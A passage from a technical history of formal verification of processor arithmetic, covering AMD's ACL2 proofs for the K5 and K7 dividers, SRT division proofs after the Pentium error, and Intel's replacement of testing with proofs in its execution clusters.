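*x*′ = (1 − *e*)(1 + *e*)/*d* = (1 − *e*²)/*d*,

so each step squares the error and roughly doubles the number of correct digits. The following table starts with 0.08 as a guess for 1/12.

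| Step | *x* | 12·*x* | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.0832 | 0.9984 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.08333312 | 0.99999744 | 0.00000256 |

The K5 gets its first guess from a 128-entry table. The leading eight bits of the divisor select an entry, which holds an eight-bit approximation of the reciprocal with a relative error below 3/512. Squaring that bound twice gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. The real program is slightly less accurate because it rounds intermediate results and approximates 2 − *d*·*x* by flipping bits instead of subtracting. Moore and colleagues proved that the final error is still below 2⁻²⁸, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹.

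They also had to prove that the table is accurate. Each entry *v* is used for every divisor *d* from some value *k* up to *k* + 1/128. Because *d*·*v* grows steadily with *d*, they only had to check that it is close to 1 at both ends. For divisors from 1 to 1 + 1/128, the entry is 255/256. The product runs from 0.9961 to 1.0039, so the error stays within 3/512, or about 0.0059. The theorem prover checked all 128 entries in about a hundredth of a second.

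### Four digits and a sticky bit

In the second stage, the program multiplies the current remainder by the approximate reciprocal and rounds the result to 24 bits to get the next quotient digit. It then subtracts that digit times *d* from the remainder and repeats. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1996) illustrates this by dividing 430 by 12 in decimal, with 0.083 as the reciprocal and digits of two significant figures.

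| Remainder | Remainder × 0.083 | Quotient digit |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 35.69 | 36 |
| −2 | −0.166 | −0.17 |
| 0.04 | 0.00332 | 0.0034 |
| −0.0008 | −0.0000664 | −0.000067 |

The digits add up to 35.833333, and the remainder is 0.000004. The first digit, 36, is too large, so it leaves a negative remainder, and the next digit corrects the error. The method works only if each remainder is exact. A 24-bit digit times a 64-bit divisor can need 88 bits, more than the registers hold, so the program multiplies the digit by each half of the divisor separately and subtracts one product after the other. The proof shows that the leading bits always cancel and the new remainder fits in 64 bits with nothing lost.

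Adding the digits is risky because rounding a number twice can give a different answer from rounding it once. Suppose the exact answer in binary is 1.01000001, and the program should round it to the nearest number with one digit after the point. The answer is slightly more than halfway from 1.0 to 1.1, so the correct result is 1.1. If the program first rounds it to 1.0100, that number is exactly halfway, and the usual rule for ties gives 1.0.

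Sticky rounding prevents this. It cuts off the extra bits, but if any of them was a 1, it sets the last remaining bit to 1. The example becomes 1.0101, which is still more than halfway, so the second rounding correctly gives 1.1. The K5 uses sticky rounding for its first two additions and the rounding rule the programmer chose for the last.

The main argument of the proof brings these pieces together. Because the remainders are exact, the true quotient is

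*p*/*d* = *q₀* + *q₁* + *q₂* + *p₃*/*d*,

where *p₃* is the remainder after three digits. The program doesn't have *p₃*/*d*, only a rounded version of it, the fourth digit *q₃*. However, each digit begins at least 23 binary places below the one before. By the fourth, the program is so far below the last bit of the answer that only the sign of the digit can affect the rounding, and *q₃* always has the same sign as *p₃*/*d*. The program therefore rounds as if it had the exact quotient.

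### What the K5 proof assumed

This proof covered microcode, not RTL. It assumed that the K5's adder, multiplier and rounding circuit worked, and that the team had translated the microcode faithfully into the prover's language. It also left out infinities, signed zeros and the special codes for invalid results, which AMD checked by exhaustive testing instead. Moore and colleagues revised the proof script several times before publishing it. Every revision corrected a mismatch between the hardware units and the script's description of them, and none exposed a bug in the algorithm.

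The prover was ACL2, which Computational Logic had been developing since 1989. Its user guides it with smaller theorems, called lemmas, and the program fills in the steps between them. The K5 proof took more than 1,600 definitions and lemmas, many of them stating facts that engineers used every day but nobody had proved by machine. In his short summary, *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division*, Moore calls these facts "floating-point folklore". Some years earlier, a respected numerical analyst had told the team that error analysis of this kind was too complicated to check mechanically.

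Brock and colleagues concede that a model checker could in principle have verified the K5 division program, because its registers and loops are finite. But they write that the model checkers of the time could often verify such programs for small numbers and rarely for the full range. They also acknowledge that their own method demanded a lot of its users. In the same years, Computational Logic used ACL2 on a Motorola signal processor, with one specialist working continuously for 31 months. Much of that time went into describing the chip, whereas the K5 team needed to describe only one program and a few arithmetic operations.

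### The square-root bug and the K7

The next ACL2 proof did find a bug that testing had missed. David Russinoff, who had moved from Computational Logic to AMD, found it while trying to prove the K5's square-root microcode correct. He and Lynch changed the code, and Russinoff proved the new version correct. Russinoff (1999), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5*, describes the change as a direct result of his analysis. Like the division proof, this one covered microcode and assumed that the underlying arithmetic circuits were correct.

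Russinoff also had to state the theorem without √2 or any other irrational number, because ACL2 doesn't have them. He proved that for any rational numbers *l* and *h* with *l*² ≤ *b* ≤ *h*², the computed root of *b* lies between the rounded values of *l* and *h*. For example, 1.4142² is just below 2 and 1.4143² is just above it. Both numbers round to 1.41 at three digits, so a program that satisfies the theorem must return 1.41. This works for any irrational root, because all numbers close enough to it round to the same value, and *l* and *h* can be as close to it as needed.

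AMD's later K7 processor put division and square root directly into hardware. It used Goldschmidt's algorithm, which multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factors until the denominator is almost 1. If the denominator is 1 − *e*, multiplying by 1 + *e* makes it 1 − *e*², so each step squares the error, as in Newton-Raphson iteration.

A proof about microcode can use addition and multiplication as basic steps, but a proof about hardware has to start from logical operations on strings of bits and show that they amount to arithmetic. One of the simpler lemmas is that OR, which gives 1 wherever either input has a 1, adds two strings if they never have a 1 in the same place. For example, 1000 OR 0011 is 1011, which in decimal is 8 + 3 = 11. In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*, Russinoff built up from such facts to theorems about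 the K7's multiplication, division and square root. The whole proof took about 250 definitions and 3,000 lemmas. It also helped determine how wide the multiplier had to be for division and square root to round correctly.

Russinoff's first attempts at the proof revealed two design flaws that some 80 million test vectors had not exposed. This is stronger evidence for the method than the K5 division proof, which confirmed a correct design. His model described the hardware at the register-transfer level (RTL), but he derived it from a C program that AMD had used for early testing, not from the code that AMD turned into the chip. The proof therefore would not have covered an error introduced between the C program and the final RTL. The model also took the addition and multiplication of whole numbers as given.

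### AMD's translator and later proofs

AMD closed much of this gap by translating RTL into ACL2 automatically. *A Case Study in Formal Verification of Register-Transfer Logic with ACL2* (Russinoff, 2000) explains that AMD had developed its own RTL language, simple enough for every statement to have a precise mathematical meaning. Russinoff used the translator to prove that the adder of the K7, sold as the Athlon, met the IEEE standard. His *Formal Verification of Floating-Point RTL at AMD Using the ACL2 Theorem Prover* describes the later form of the method, which accepts a subset of Verilog, a standard chip design language. Engineers wrote the specifications in almost the same language as the designs, and the translator converted both.

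The translator could contain errors, so AMD tested the Athlon model before relying on it. *Industrial Hardware and Software Verification with ACL2* (Hunt, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2016) reports that AMD ran 100 million test vectors through both the model and the company's own RTL simulator and compared the results. AMD thus still used testing to show that the two descriptions of the chip agreed, but used proof to verify the arithmetic.

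AMD later applied ACL2 to the elementary floating-point operations of the Opteron and its desktop processors. The lemmas that had made up most of the work on the K5 became a shared library, which by 2014 held more than 600 lemmas from fifteen years of work (O'Leary and Russinoff, *Modeling Algorithms in SystemC and ACL2*, 2014). Later proofs could also cover more detail. Seidel (2011) used a Verilog translator to verify an x86 multiplier that also performs division and square root, including all the bit-level details of the production RTL. Engineers had to check only certain pre-designed blocks separately, by comparing the finished circuits with their RTL.

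The programme went deeper into arithmetic but did not spread far beyond it. In *A Mathematical Approach to RTL Verification*, Russinoff (2007) still described the programme's focus as the elementary floating-point operations. Sumners recalls in *Formal Verif. At AMD.. then and now.. ACL2 or not* that AMD mostly tried commercial model checkers on cache controllers and the chips that connect a processor to memory. Kaufmann and Moore acknowledge in *Industrial Proofs with ACL2* that the K5, Athlon and Opteron contained many unverified parts, and that even a verified unit could fail if another part of the chip sent it inputs that the theorem excluded.

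### Proofs about the Pentium's kind of divider

The K5 and K7 divided by multiplication, so the AMD proofs did not directly apply to the Intel design that had failed, which used SRT division. University and government researchers worked on that design. Brock and colleagues write that almost all the new research on machine-checked division after the Pentium error concerned SRT.

To prove an SRT divider correct, engineers must show that each step computes *p*′ = 4(*p* − *q*·*d*), where *p* is the remainder, *q* the quotient digit and *d* the divisor, and that the choice of *q* keeps the remainder within its bound, |*p*| ≤ 8*d*/3. Both properties are about numbers, but ordinary model checkers work with properties of single bits, such as "A has the bus". Engineers can in principle rewrite an equation between numbers as one logical formula per bit, but for multiplication the decision diagrams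 that represent those formulas grow exponentially with the number of bits.

Bryant showed in 1995 that binary decision diagrams could still handle a single step of the division. He used them to check the bound on the remainder, and argued that Intel could have found its bad table entries this way. The technique was published in 1986, so it was available to Intel well before the recall. But Bryant's analysis covered only one step at the level of bits, and did not connect the steps into a theorem about quotients.

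Edmund Clarke and Xudong Zhao, working with Manpreet Khaira, removed part of this restriction in 1996 with word-level model checking. Their version of the model checker accepts properties that contain equations and inequalities between whole numbers, so a user can write the recurrence for *p*′ and the bound on *p* almost as written above. The program could handle such properties because it stored numbers differently. Bryant and Yirng-An Chen had shown a year earlier how a diagram could represent a number by the contribution of each bit. A three-bit number *x* is 4*x₂* + 2*x₁* + *x₀*, and its product with another number *y* is 4*x₂y* + 2*x₁y* + *x₀y*. Every term contains *y*, so the diagram needs only one copy of *y*, and its size grows in proportion to the total number of bits.

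Clarke's group used this representation for data and kept ordinary case-by-case diagrams for control signals. They verified an SRT circuit similar to the Pentium's, not Intel's own RTL. The search was automatic, but each run applied to only one circuit width.

Clarke and Zhao also proved the algorithm with Steven German, using a theorem prover that could do algebra. Harald Rueß, Natarajan Shankar and Mandayam Srivas of the research institute SRI International used another prover, PVS, to establish a more general result. Moore and colleagues summarise it as a proof that SRT division works in any base *r*. For digits from −*a* to *a* in base *r*, each digit must lie within *a*/(*r* − 1) of *p*/*d*, and the bound on the remainder becomes

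|*p*| ≤ *r*·*a*·*d*/(*r* − 1),

which gives the Pentium's bound of 8*d*/3 when *r* is 4 and *a* is 2. A model checker can test this for particular values of *r* and a particular number of bits. A theorem prover can treat *r* and the number of bits as unknowns and prove the statement for all of them.

PVS also lets users leave cells in a lookup table blank, but it then requires a proof that no input reaches a blank cell. If someone had entered the Pentium's table with the supposedly unused cells blank, the proof would have failed at the five blank cells that a division can reach.

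Brock and colleagues point out, however, that these SRT proofs dealt with exact quotients and did not define floating-point numbers or rounding. Paul Miner of NASA supplied those definitions soon afterwards and proved in PVS that a general class of subtractive division algorithms, which includes SRT, meets the IEEE rules when followed by a correct rounding step. His proof covered an algorithm, not a commercial circuit. AMD later verified a commercial SRT circuit, the integer divider of its Llano processor. In *A Mechanically Verified Commercial SRT Divider*, Russinoff proves the divider correct through a series of increasingly detailed models, from the abstract algorithm down to the RTL. In his view, earlier published work had stopped at the high-level algorithm.

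### The Pentium Pro proof

Intel's first large proof used the new word-level methods on the Pentium Pro. In 1996, a group that included Chen, Clarke, Khaira, Zhao and Intel's John O'Leary reported that it had verified the individual circuits of an Intel floating-point unit with a word-level model checker. Even word-level model checking could not handle a complete instruction, so the group split each operation into smaller properties and extracted the part of the circuit relevant to each.

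A proof that division is correct has to connect separate results of this kind. For example, one result might show that the circuit for a single step keeps the remainder within its bound, and another that the rounding circuit rounds its input correctly. The proof must also show that the repeated steps produce the quotient, and that the rounding circuit receives enough of it. In 1999, O'Leary, Zhao, Rob Gerth and Carl Seger described a proof that made these connections. They wrote a formal specification based on the IEEE standard and Intel's documentation, verified pieces of the hardware by model checking, and joined the results in a theorem prover.

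The proof covered addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root, remainder, and conversions between whole and floating-point numbers. It applied to the gate-level description of a commercial chip, a lower level of the design than either the K5 proof or the first K7 proof covered. It did not cover functions such as sine and logarithm, or the rest of the processor. Intel had been selling the Pentium Pro since 1995, so the proof came too late to prevent a faulty chip from going on sale, but it could show that the methods worked on a real design.

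### Harrison's proofs for Itanium

Intel's Itanium raised a different problem because its instruction set, IA-64, had no instruction for division or square root. The hardware provided a rough approximation, and software refined it. IA-64 allowed many combinations of precision and exponent range, so Intel recommended different programs for different formats. *Formal verification of IA-64 division & square root software* (Harrison, 1999) presented proofs that these programs were correct. Harrison used HOL Light, a theorem prover he wrote that builds every proof from a small number of basic logical rules, so an error in its more elaborate parts can't make it accept a false theorem.

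The software relied on an instruction called fused multiply-add, which computes *a*·*b* + *c* and rounds only at the end. Newton-Raphson iteration uses the small difference between 1 and *d*·*x* to improve *x*. For example, if *d* = 1.23 and *x* = 0.813, their product is 0.99999. A machine that keeps three decimal digits and rounds the product before subtracting it from 1 gets 1.00, and the difference is lost. A fused operation subtracts before rounding and gives 0.00001.

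For square roots, the Itanium supplied an approximation of 1/√*a* with a relative error of at most about 2⁻⁸·⁸⁵. Each Newton-Raphson step, *y*′ = *y*(3 − *a*·*y*²)/2, turns a small error *e* into about 1.5*e*². In exact arithmetic, three steps would reduce the error to about 2⁻⁶⁷. This is accurate enough to determine a 64-bit result in almost every case, but if the true root is extremely close to the midpoint between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, a tiny error can make the result round the wrong way.

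The true root can never fall exactly on such a midpoint. Apart from its scale, a midpoint between two 64-bit numbers is an odd whole number of 65 bits. Its square is also odd and has at least 129 bits, so the square can't be a 64-bit input. Very few inputs have roots even close to a midpoint, and a method Marius Cornea-Hasegan published in 1998 makes use of this. It settles those few inputs by direct calculation and covers all the others with a general error bound. Division has difficult cases too, and Harrison's proofs had to account for them. He found that the closer analysis also led to faster versions of some of Intel's division programs.

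Harrison's proofs covered algorithms written as short sequences of machine instructions, but not the RTL. They assumed that the multiply-add and approximation instructions behaved as Intel specified. Other Intel engineers were responsible for proving the fused multiply-add circuit correct, using symbolic simulation of the RTL. Harrison later extended his work to functions such as sine. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) begins its history of the field with his HOL Light proofs and Russinoff's proofs at AMD, and notes that today's automatic solvers still fail on fused multiply-add because of the multiplication inside it.

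## How Intel moved from adding proofs to replacing tests, 1997 to 2021

Intel's proof for the Pentium Pro covered a chip that was already on sale. With the Pentium 4, Intel's product engineers began using formal verification on a large scale while still designing the processor. They started writing its RTL in late 1996, first joined the parts into a model of the whole chip in spring 1997, and sent the design to the factory in December 1999. Over the next decade, Intel went further in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations, where it first cut back testing and then dropped most of it.

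### A second check on the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL, far more than anyone could prove correct. The team focused its proofs on the floating-point units and the logic that decodes instructions, because bugs in both had previously reached released chips.

Intel used formal proof in addition to its usual tests. Schubert explains in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* that simulation would catch most bugs quickly, and formal verification would follow, "leaving no stone unturned", to make sure no rare cases remained. The two efforts ran almost independently and partly overlapped. Intel accepted this because simulation was still the more efficient way to find obvious bugs.

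By tape-out, the team had built more than 10,000 proofs, most of them by model checking, and it kept rerunning them as the RTL changed. Engineers had recorded 7,855 bugs in the chip's logic by then.

| How engineers found the bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Simulating one cluster | 3,411 |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 |
| Reading the code | 1,554 |
| Formal verification, equivalence checking and minor methods | 492 |

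Formal verification found just over 100 of these, or a little more than 1%, but the team believed that every other check before manufacture would have missed about 20 of them. Schubert, two years later, counts 18 critical bugs, and says senior experts on the project classed some of them as likely to have reached silicon without formal verification. Several had nothing to do with arithmetic. The decoder gave the wrong length for an illegal instruction in one alignment. The trace cache, which stores decoded instructions, could drop valid data and hang the processor. A deadlock between clusters took 21 clock cycles to develop and involved logic by several designers, none of whom could have considered every such sequence.

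These are judgements by people who worked on the programme. For one of the bugs, though, the odds of finding it by chance are known.

### Two bugs in addition and multiplication

The team singled out one bug in each of two floating-point instructions, FADD (addition) and FMUL (multiplication). In FADD, a 72-bit adder wrongly signalled a carry out of its top column for one specific combination of inputs.

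The FMUL bug affected rounding. It occurred only when the processor was set to round up, and only for pairs of numbers of the form

*A* = *X*·2ⁱ⁺¹⁵ + 2ⁱ and *B* = *Y*·2ʲ⁺¹⁵ + 2ʲ, with *i* + *j* = 54,

where *X* and *Y* are any whole numbers that fit in the register. Read from the right, *A* has *i* zeros, then a single 1, then at least 14 more zeros. *B* has the same pattern with *j* zeros. Their product is

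*A*·*B* = 2⁵⁴(*XY*·2³⁰ + (*X* + *Y*)·2¹⁵ + 1),

so it also ends in a lone 1 with at least 14 zeros above it. The full product is about twice as long as the result, and the processor discards the lower part, including this 1. A sticky bit should record that the discarded part was not zero, but for these pairs the circuit set it incorrectly. If nothing else shows that the product is inexact, the processor doesn't round up, and the result is one unit too small in its last place.

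A random multiplication has about a 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ chance of meeting these conditions. Before tape-out, several thousand computers had simulated 2.4 × 10¹¹ clock cycles of the Pentium 4 or its parts, equivalent to about four minutes on a 1 GHz chip. Even if every cycle had multiplied a new random pair, the chance of hitting the bug would have been about

(2.4 × 10¹¹) / (5 × 10²⁰) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in two billion. Tests of the finished chip would hardly have helped. At 1.5 GHz, with one random multiplication per tick, the bug would appear about once in 10,000 years, against once in 75 minutes for the Pentium's division error.

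The bug was somewhat easier to find than these figures suggest, because testers don't rely on purely random numbers. A test generator that favoured long runs of zeros would have hit it more often. The team still thought that either bug could easily have survived all testing and led to a recall like the one in 1994. But most programs round to the nearest number instead of always rounding up, so the FMUL bug would have been harder to demonstrate in a spreadsheet than the division error.

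### How two kinds of proof verified the divider

Intel also had to verify the Pentium 4's new divider, which used SRT division, like the flawed Pentium, and produced two bits of the quotient per clock cycle. *Proof Engineering in the Large* describes how Kaivola and Kohatsu verified the divider's RTL. The unit had more than 7,000 storage elements and carried out about twenty variants of division, remainder and square root.

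A simplified version of the algorithm shows how the proof works. To divide *N* by *D*, the circuit keeps a quotient *Q*, which starts at 0, and a remainder *R*, which starts at *N*. On each turn it picks a digit *q*, which is 1 if *R* is at least *D* and 0 otherwise. After *i* turns, the next turn computes

*Q*′ = *Q* + *q*/2ⁱ and *R*′ = 2(*R* − *q*·*D*).

The proof rests on an invariant. After *i* turns,

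*N* = *Q*·*D* + *R*/2ⁱ, and *R* is less than 2*D*.

The table shows the first four turns for 1.5 ÷ 1.25.

| Turns completed | Digit | *Q* | *R* | *Q*·*D* + *R*/2ⁱ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column never changes. Since *R* stays below 2*D*, the term *R*/2ⁱ shrinks towards zero, and *Q* approaches the true quotient, 1.2.

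Decision diagrams can't handle this invariant directly because it multiplies *Q* by *D*. A single turn, however, involves only comparing, subtracting and shifting. Kaivola and Kohatsu therefore used symbolic trajectory evaluation, the form of symbolic simulation that marks irrelevant signals as unknown, to check that one turn of the real circuit changes the bits of *Q* and *R* correctly. They then used a theorem prover to show that these operations on bits match the arithmetic, and that

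*Q*′·*D* + *R*′/2ⁱ⁺¹ = *Q*·*D* + *q*·*D*/2ⁱ + (*R* − *q*·*D*)/2ⁱ = *Q*·*D* + *R*/2ⁱ.

The invariant therefore holds after any number of loop iterations. They verified the rounding circuit in the same way, using symbolic trajectory evaluation to show that it rounds correctly if its inputs meet certain conditions, and the theorem prover to show that the loop always delivers such inputs.

The pieces of the circuit that suited the proof rarely matched the designers' modules. Kaivola and Kohatsu still worked from the actual RTL instead of a tidier model, because the Pentium's division error and all the errors they found themselves came from low-level details.

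After proving one operation correct, the team expected the others to be easy. The first proof ran to about 15,000 lines, and copying it for every variant would have produced 300,000. They reorganised it to share common parts and covered all the variants in 45,000 lines, but they spent more time rewriting proofs than writing them. The work took about two and a half person-years.

Intel's proofs revealed no errors in the original divider, for which they were written. Rerunning them on a later chip based on the Pentium 4 revealed a few errors, caused by parallel operations interfering with one another.

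Kaivola and Narasimhan, in *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier*, used the same combination of methods. Multiplying *A* by *B* is hard for decision diagrams, but multiplying *A* by one small digit of *B* is not. If the digits are *b₀*, *b₁*, *b₂* and so on, each *k* places above the last, then

*A*·*B* = *A*·*b₀* + *A*·*b₁*·2ᵏ + *A*·*b₂*·2²ᵏ + … .

Symbolic trajectory evaluation can check the circuits that form these smaller products and those that add them. The theorem prover supplies the equation that combines the results. Intel therefore no longer needed the special diagrams for whole numbers that it had used on the Pentium Pro.

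By 2003, according to Schubert, nobody had found a design error in any part of the Pentium 4 that Intel had formally verified. Engineers reused much of the work on later chips, where new proofs took less than half the original time. Schubert also reported that Intel planned to reduce the overlap between proof and testing on its next design.

### Core 2: one team for proofs and tests

Before the Core 2, which launched in 2006, Intel had mainly used proofs to verify floating-point circuits and other high-risk calculations. On the Core 2, it used them for almost all the execution cluster's datapaths, the circuits through which data passes as the processor computes a result. Kaivola and colleagues write that this was also the first project to put formal verifiers and testers in a single team, and to test less where a proof already covered the design.

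*Relational STE and Theorem Proving* (O'Leary, Kaivola and Melham, 2013) goes further and lists the Core 2 among the designs whose entire execution cluster Intel successfully verified. The narrower description is probably more accurate, since Kaivola and colleagues describe the proofs about control logic and stored state as added for the next design, the Core i7.

### Core i7: proof instead of testing

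The Core i7's execution cluster carried out more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction, the simpler steps that a processor breaks each program instruction into. The project began with separate teams for proof and testing. While designers were still writing the RTL, Intel decided to wind down testing of this cluster because formal verification had worked well on earlier chips.

The team still used simulation extensively for basic checks early on, moderately for harder inputs, and as a temporary backup where proofs were late. But it completely dropped coverage-driven testing, which is normally the main verification method.

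Five to eight people worked on the verification at any time, which was the same as or slightly more than Intel would normally assign to testing a cluster. The work took about twenty person-years. A project with 500 engineers over two to three years takes 1,000 to 1,500 person-years, so the verification took between 1% and 2% of the total.

#### Checking one microinstruction

*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) gives a small example of how Intel uses symbolic trajectory evaluation. A circuit for 16-bit numbers can also compute the bitwise OR of two 8-bit numbers. The engineer sets the control signals to the fixed values that select this operation. On the clock tick when the operation starts, the data inputs carry the variables *a₀* to *a₇* and *b₀* to *b₇*. At all other times they carry X, for "unknown", and the circuit's stored values also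 start as X.

Two ticks later, the lowest output bit should be "*a₀* or *b₀*", the next "*a₁* or *b₁*", and so on. If so, a single run has covered all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. It has also covered every state the circuit might have started in, since the result contains no unknown values.

For the Core i7, the team proved a statement of this kind for every microinstruction *op* and every port, or entry point, where it can start:

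if *D*, *Dₑ* and *Dᵢ* hold, then *wb* = spec(*op*, *src*).

Here *src* is the input data, *wb* is the result the circuit writes back, and spec is the formal specification. *D* contains the basic conditions for running the operation on that port, *Dₑ* contains assumptions about signals from outside the cluster, and *Dᵢ* contains assumptions about control signals inside it. When a proof failed, the engineers looked for a missing assumption or a mistake in the specification. They fixed what they found and tried again until the proof succeeded or they had identified a bug in the design.

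Symbolic simulation could handle most microinstructions in one piece, but the team had to divide addition into cases and split multiplication and division into stages, as on the Pentium 4. New instructions for searching text also needed special treatment.

Writing the specifications took much of the effort. Two volumes of Intel's manuals describe the instructions that programmers use, but many internal microinstructions had little documentation. The manuals also leave some results undefined, yet a new chip may still have to match older chips in those cases, so the team had to work out which undefined results really didn't matter.

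#### An invariant with 800 parts

The proof for each microinstruction relies on the assumptions in *Dₑ* and *Dᵢ*, so the team had to justify these too. For the internal assumptions in *Dᵢ*, the team used an invariant about the cluster's control signals. They showed that the invariant holds when the chip finishes starting up, that if it holds on one tick it also holds on the next, and that it implies these assumptions.

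This invariant had roughly 800 parts, mainly because the chip saves power by switching off the clock in circuits that are not in use. A storage element keeps its old value while its clock is off. Suppose two input signals are never both 1, and the circuit copies each into its own storage element. If both copies update on every tick, they are never both 1 either. But if one clock can stop while the other runs, one copy may be old while the other is new, and engineers must prove separately that the two are never both 1. People had to find these facts and write them down, which Kaivola and colleagues call "something of a black art".

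The team also had to prove that data moves correctly between microinstructions. A result often goes straight from one calculation to the next without passing through the main registers, so the team had to prove that each calculation receives the right data this way. Other proofs showed that stored values, such as floating-point settings, change only when a microinstruction is supposed to change them.

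The team tested its assumptions about signals from outside the execution cluster by automatically turning each one into a checker that reported any violation during simulations of the whole chip. These checks exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict. The proof of the cluster still depended partly on simulation, because nobody had proved that the neighbouring clusters always behave as assumed.

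The RTL kept changing, so the team reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week. This took a fraction of the computing that simulation tests would have needed. By tape-out, the team had finished the proofs about calculations and control signals, but some of the work on shortcuts and most of the work on stored values remained.

#### The bugs that the proofs missed

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first chips, and Intel fixed them before it began selling the processor. Simulation of the whole chip had caught two others before tape-out.

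| Fault | Where it appeared | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip wrongly signalled a special event when it passed certain 64-bit data directly to a floating-point store | First chips | The specification treated the signal as irrelevant in this case |
| When two threads sent a setting at the same time, one thread's value replaced the other's | First chips | The team had not yet verified this logic |
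| Some memory accesses that crossed the limit of valid addresses produced the wrong type of fault | First chips | The cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself was wrong |
| Some very small floating-point results were marked as inexact although they were exact | Full-chip simulation | The RTL and the specification both came from an earlier project and missed an intended change |
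| Reading certain stored constants corrupted the outcome of the next comparison | Full-chip simulation | The team had not finished the proofs about control signals |

Two of these bugs got through because the proofs were late, and the other three because the specification was wrong. The simulation reference model also described what the chip should do, and Kaivola and colleagues think that mechanically comparing it with the formal specifications would probably have exposed at least two of the three specification errors.

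Kaivola and colleagues also report that fewer bugs reached silicon from the execution cluster than from any other. This is good evidence that proof could safely replace most of the testing there, but it doesn't show that the other clusters would have done as well with the same approach. They don't give the other clusters' totals, and some clusters are harder to get right. On the Pentium 4, for example, the memory cluster produced about a quarter of all bugs, more than any other part of the hardware.

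### Routine use after the Core i7

Intel kept using the method. Seger reported in 2015 that the company routinely verified all of the more than 3,000 microinstructions in the execution cluster, along with control logic, power-saving features and test circuits. He also reported that formal verification was the main check on this cluster before manufacture. By January 2016, according to O'Leary, Intel had tens of designs in progress and more than a million lines of specifications and verification scripts. Many of the proofs descended from those for the Pentium 4.

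Bar Kama and Kaivola report that there were over 5,000 microinstructions by 2021. They write that Intel had formally verified the datapaths of every Core execution cluster since 2005, as well as the arithmetic circuits in most of its Atom processors and graphics chips. By then engineers knew the method well enough to adapt it to finding leaks of secret data.

They also say that arithmetic proof had been a priority at Intel since the division error of 1994. Intel had funded relevant research before the error, and the cost of the recall continued to matter afterward. O'Leary cites a 2003 Intel analysis that put the cost of a similar bug at $12 billion, based on the number of chips Intel was selling by then. *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022) adds that errors in basic calculations tend to be visible to customers and "un-patchable".

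Kaivola and Bar Kama also describe how Intel made some of these proofs much faster. Different operations share the same circuits, so when checking an addition, for example, the simulator may waste time working out what a multiplier next to the adder is doing. Their method starts with a rough simulation that keeps the fixed control values and discards any complicated expression. It then works backwards from the result, one tick at a time, to find which signals could have affected it. If the control values show that the result comes from the adder, everything in the multiplier becomes X, and the full simulation ignores it.

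Intel applied this method when it added instructions for 16-bit floating-point numbers. Because these numbers are short, engineers could verify even multiplication and division without splitting them into stages. Preparing the proof for fused multiply-add took a couple of weeks instead of several quarters. Division and square root took six to eight weeks.

The team found its first bug in less than a week. In another case, fused multiply-add received these inputs:

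| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| *a* | 1.375 × 2⁻¹³ |
| *b* | 1.0888671875 |
| *c* | −1.9970703125 × 2⁻¹³ |

The exact value of *a*·*b* + *c* is about −0.99976 × 2⁻¹⁴. The smallest number that this format can hold at full precision is 2⁻¹⁴, and the processor was in a mode that replaces anything smaller with zero. The design should have rounded the result to −2⁻¹⁴ first, which is just large enough to keep, but it returned zero. Engineers found the bug early enough to correct it before manufacture.

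For the standard 32-bit and 64-bit formats, experts still have to split the harder operations into stages. Kaivola and Bar Kama write that dividers remain the most difficult.

### How Intel checked the rest of the chip

The execution cluster is only one of four main clusters in a processor core. The front-end cluster fetches and decodes instructions, the out-of-order cluster decides when each microinstruction runs, and the memory cluster handles access to data. Each has a few hundred thousand lines of RTL. The microcode is about as complex as a cluster, and a chip with several cores needs further logic to connect them.

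Intel relied mainly on simulation for these other parts. It first simulated single clusters, in test environments that imitated the signals from neighbouring clusters, and then the full chip. On the Pentium 4, testers tracked almost 2.5 million situations inside individual units and more than 250,000 that involved several units. By tape-out, the tests had produced nearly 90% of the single-unit situations and 75% of the multi-unit ones.

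Measuring coverage could also reveal large gaps in testing. The Pentium 4 team found that its main set of 12,000 tests exercised less than 10% of the possible paths through the microcode. The test writers had arranged memory to avoid time-consuming faults, because the simulator ran at only about three cycles per second. The team changed the tests and found several bugs in paths that nobody had tried.

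The Core 2 followed the same pattern outside the execution cluster. *Practical Methods in Coverage-Oriented Verification of the Merom Microprocessor* (Gluska, 2006) describes a design of six clusters, which engineers checked mostly by simulating one cluster at a time. They measured coverage only in the later part of the project and left about 60% of the test plan out of the measurements to concentrate on the riskiest areas. The coverage work uncovered about 80 bugs, 8% of those found in that period. Gluska writes that the team used formal verification "selectively according to complexity and capacity", and that relatively few bugs reached silicon.

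Intel did prove some properties of the other clusters. On the Pentium 4, Schubert says, the team aimed to verify the most critical quarter of the properties in two-thirds of the chip before manufacture, and it exceeded that goal. One property engineers wanted to prove was that a scheduler always picks the oldest microinstruction that is ready to run. With their first tools, they had to split the problem into hundreds of parts and could prove only that the scheduler picks some microinstruction whenever at least one is ready. They later proved the full property with a more powerful form of symbolic trajectory evaluation, which can handle properties over unlimited time.

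The new tool also reduced the work of proving a property of the memory unit. The original proof took about 12 person-quarters, or three person-years. Redoing it took five person-quarters for the next version of the chip and one and a half for the version after that. But each of these proofs covered one property, while the proofs for the Core i7's execution cluster aimed to specify everything the cluster did.

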